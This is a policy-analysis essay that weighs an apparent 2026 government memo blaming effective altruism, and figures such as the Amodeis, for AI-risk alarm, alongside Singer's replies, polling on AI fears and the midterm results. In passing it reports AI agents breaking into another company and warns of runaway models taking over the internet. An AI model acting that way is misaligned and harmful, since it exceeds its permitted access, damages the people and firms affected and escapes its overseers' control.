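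Effective altruism also doesn't explain who spoke up in September. Those calling to slow down included Musk, who had recently helped publicise an attack on the movement, and Altman, who ran a company whose own agents had just broken into another company. If the calls had come only from people with ties to effective altruism, that would have been some evidence for the memo's story. Executives may have had commercial reasons for wanting rules, but that is a different accusation, and it would apply to executives with no interest in charity.

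### Whether Amodei helped to found it

The memo names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who "built" the network and calls their connections "The Anthropic knot". Karnofsky, Daniela's husband, was once Dario's roommate, and Bankman-Fried invested early in Anthropic. AFP describes Dario as a key figure in the movement's early days who now keeps his distance from it.

People at Anthropic have denied a connection to effective altruism for some time. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired, "I don't identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined Anthropic early, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews that he isn't a member of the movement.

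The memo is about what Dario Amodei did fifteen years ago, and these denials are weak evidence about that because they address only the present. Someone who has left a movement can truthfully say that he doesn't belong to it, even if he once helped to build it. The company also had a reason to distance itself from effective altruism, since it was preparing to sell shares while the government was attacking the movement by name.

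The memo's case is not much better. Histories of the movement credit Karnofsky, Hassenfeld, MacAskill and Ord with its first organisations, and sharing a flat with a founder doesn't show that Amodei was one. It is fair to say that he was close to the people who started effective altruism and was probably involved early on. Calling him one of its builders would require evidence of what he built, such as early donation records, lists of trustees or his writing from the time.

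### What the memo leaves out

Much of the memo has little to do with AI. It brings up abortion, veganism and Bankman-Fried, and accuses the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens" and "shrimp over families". Curi and Caputo note that the memo doesn't directly tie the most provocative of these subjects to Amodei.

The complaint about foreigners is a hostile description of something many effective altruists believe. An October essay in The New Republic compares a programme that spends $10,000 a week helping former prisoners find work with giving out mosquito nets. A net costs $2 to $5 and every 600 nets save a child's life, so saving a life costs $1,200 to $3,000, and the weekly budget would save three to eight children. Someone who thinks people owe more to their fellow citizens than to strangers can reasonably reject this way of choosing. But that argument about charity has no bearing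 on whether AI is dangerous, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill Americans too.

The memo also says the movement puts hypothetical future people ahead of the living. In a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists, 61 per cent would have given the movement's resources to relieving present human and animal suffering, and 35 per cent to long-term causes, which then included AI safety. Singer, who cites the survey in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, concedes that opinion in the movement has since shifted towards AI.

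As Axios describes it, the memo portrays effective altruists as neglecting America for the sake of foreigners and shrimp. Axios's description doesn't mention the hopes with which this history began, when Yudkowsky wanted to reach the singularity as fast as possible and was ready to evade regulators, or that Open Philanthropy later helped to fund OpenAI. Left-wing critics put those hopes at the centre. The New Republic's essay calls effective altruism a "moral permission structure" that helps very rich Americans feel good about their wealth, and lists Musk and Peter Thiel among those who have funded parts of it.

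Including the optimists would have weakened the memo's story in two ways. First, it would have embarrassed the memo's intended reader, because a complete account of the pipeline would include Thiel and Musk, who have both backed Trump. Thiel helped fund Yudkowsky's institute and DeepMind, and Musk co-founded OpenAI partly out of fear.

The other problem is that the advocates' past makes their warnings harder to dismiss. Suppose that someone who dislikes all new technology would warn about AI 90 per cent of the time if it were dangerous and 80 per cent of the time if it were safe. That person's warning hardly changes the odds. If someone who had longed to build AI would warn 40 per cent of the time if it were dangerous but only 10 per cent of the time if it were safe, the warning multiplies the odds of danger by four. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that the enthusiast isn't exaggerating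 AI's power for other reasons, which left-wing critics would dispute.)

### The administration's reasons

Trump's officials have a better argument than the one in the memo. They say that a slowdown would put the United States behind China, and *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also worry about the stock market, which depends heavily on AI companies.

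The worry about China is serious, and Amodei shares it. In July he wrote about the danger of authoritarian governments building more powerful models than America's, according to Willison. Whether a slowdown would lead to that depends on how long it lasts and who takes part. If American companies were nine months ahead, they could spend three months on testing and still be six months ahead. A two-year halt would give China the lead unless China also stopped. The worry is a strong argument against a long halt by one country, but a much weaker one against a short halt. It is also a reason to seek an agreement with China rather than rule one out. Singer admits that nobody has solved the problem of getting every company and country to slow down together.

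Growth deserves more weight than safety advocates usually give it. Suppose a year's pause cost the United States half a per cent of its output, or about $150 billion. Kommersant reports Amodei's fear that within six to twelve months a swarm of runaway models could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the damage were $500 billion, the pause would have to lower the chance of such an attack by 30 percentage points to pay for itself, which is a lot to expect from one year's research. The case for a pause is much stronger if the danger includes billions of deaths, so the economic argument depends on how likely that is.

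Trump told Huang that "the robots will not be taking over." This fits poorly with his officials' argument about China, since someone who thinks the danger is a hoax has no reason to weigh it against the race. Officials who believe that the danger is real but that losing to China would be worse could say so without attacking a charity movement. Forlini suggests the officials are attacking the movement to discredit the wider anxiety about AI before Congress turns that anxiety into law.

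### How the movement replied

Singer published at least two replies. In the Spanish one, he wrote that he had at first taken the Defense Department's slogan for satire, and that it was odd for an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency to object to effectiveness. He thought the memo exaggerated his importance to the movement and brought up his most controversial opinions on other subjects without showing that they had influenced the movement.

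He wrote in English, "I am not an AI doomer." He has often criticised the attention that some effective altruists pay to extinction, but he now thinks controlling AI is no longer a distant concern. He fears that Trump will make it a partisan issue, as he did with climate change, and so prevent the international cooperation it needs.

Singer also defends the movement by citing an estimate that donations to charities recommended by GiveWell will save more than 340,000 lives, although he puts those donations at $2.6 billion in one reply and $1.4 billion in the other. Even the higher figure works out to about $7,600 a life, which is impressive. But the movement's work on mosquito nets, like its work on shrimp, is irrelevant to whether AI is dangerous. Singer's claim that effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI might not do what people wanted is more relevant, and the incidents of 2026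 support that warning.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement but doesn't direct it, was more conciliatory. Its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP that the ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". He acknowledged that AI safety gets the most emphasis now, but said global health has received much more money for years and that it would be false to say "EA is AI safety". Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that the movement has no leader, even if its story sometimes goes untold. But having no leader is a disadvantage when a government is attacking the movement, because no one can speak for it or expel anybody from it.

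### What the polls can show

Politico's poll became the best-known measure of public opinion that month. In it, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 17 per cent who thought it almost certainly would, 20 per cent who saw a significant risk and 26 per cent who saw a moderate one. Another 22 per cent saw very little risk or none. About 61 per cent of Republicans and 70 per cent of Democrats saw at least a moderate risk. Forty-eight per cent of Americans wanted to pause AI development, and 31 per cent wanted it to continue.

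The poll can't show that hostility to AI has grown since the administration began its campaign, though Forlini cites it as a sign of this. It is better evidence of how frightened people already were. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), the pollster, a London firm that shares the name Public First with the American campaign network, questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. Most of them probably answered before they could have seen the Defense Department's slogan, and nearly all of them in a week when Coxon and Amodei were in the news.

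Other polls asked different questions, so comparing them is risky. At the end of September Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent concerned about a possible threat to human survival. That looks like a rise of ten points only if being "concerned" is the same as seeing a moderate risk. In March an Ipsos poll had found 66 per cent agreeing that AI development should slow down. Part of the difference between that and Politico's 48 per cent for a pause is probably due to wording, because CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. The lower figure therefore does not by itself show that the administration was winning.

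A pollster could measure the campaign's effect by asking the same question before and after it, or by showing the slogan to a randomly chosen half of a sample. Without such a test, the polls support only the conclusion that the campaign did not make the fear go away. Quinnipiac's respondents also worried more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards. Many people who want AI regulated may therefore have no strong view on superintelligence.

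### The November elections

Democrats won control of Congress in November (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). NDTV Profit counted ten winners among the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First, which wants stricter AI rules. The winners included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, had backed 41 winners out of 48, with two races still uncalled.

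Many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats, which helps explain its higher success rate (85 per cent against 59). If 36 of its 48 candidates were certain to win, only five of the other twelve won. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

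The most surprising defeat was that of the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that a network close to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million backing Graham. Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

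It is hard to tell how much of this was about AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes national conditions that strongly disfavored Republicans, so those who lost might have lost even without Leading the Future's involvement. Both AI networks had also largely withdrawn direct support from candidates in most general elections.

Where AI did matter, voters were often thinking about data centres. Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio both campaigned on unease about them and beat Republican incumbents. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports exit polls in which 56 per cent of voters called "AI and data centers" crucial or a major factor in their decision, but the question combined the two. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites an Associated Press poll that links the concern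 to water supplies and electricity prices. Somebody who votes against a data centre over an electricity bill may never have heard of effective altruism. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats this opposition and the fear of extinction as distinct, which seems right.

Alex Bores's loss in New York's June primary is another result that should not be read as a verdict on AI policy. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same state AI law as Bores and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Leading the Future had campaigned hard against Bores, but the district chose someone who agreed with him about AI. Encode AI's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, argued that the attacks had helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before they began.

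Effective altruism was not on any ballot, so these results don't measure what voters thought of it. After the election, conservative publications kept attacking the movement. *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard*, published in the student publication The Harvard Salient, accused it of paying organisers to convert undergraduates. The government seems to have taken no new steps against effective altruism by 4 December. Anthropic's share sale in November set a record, although Curi and Caputo had thought the government's hostility might worry the company's investors.
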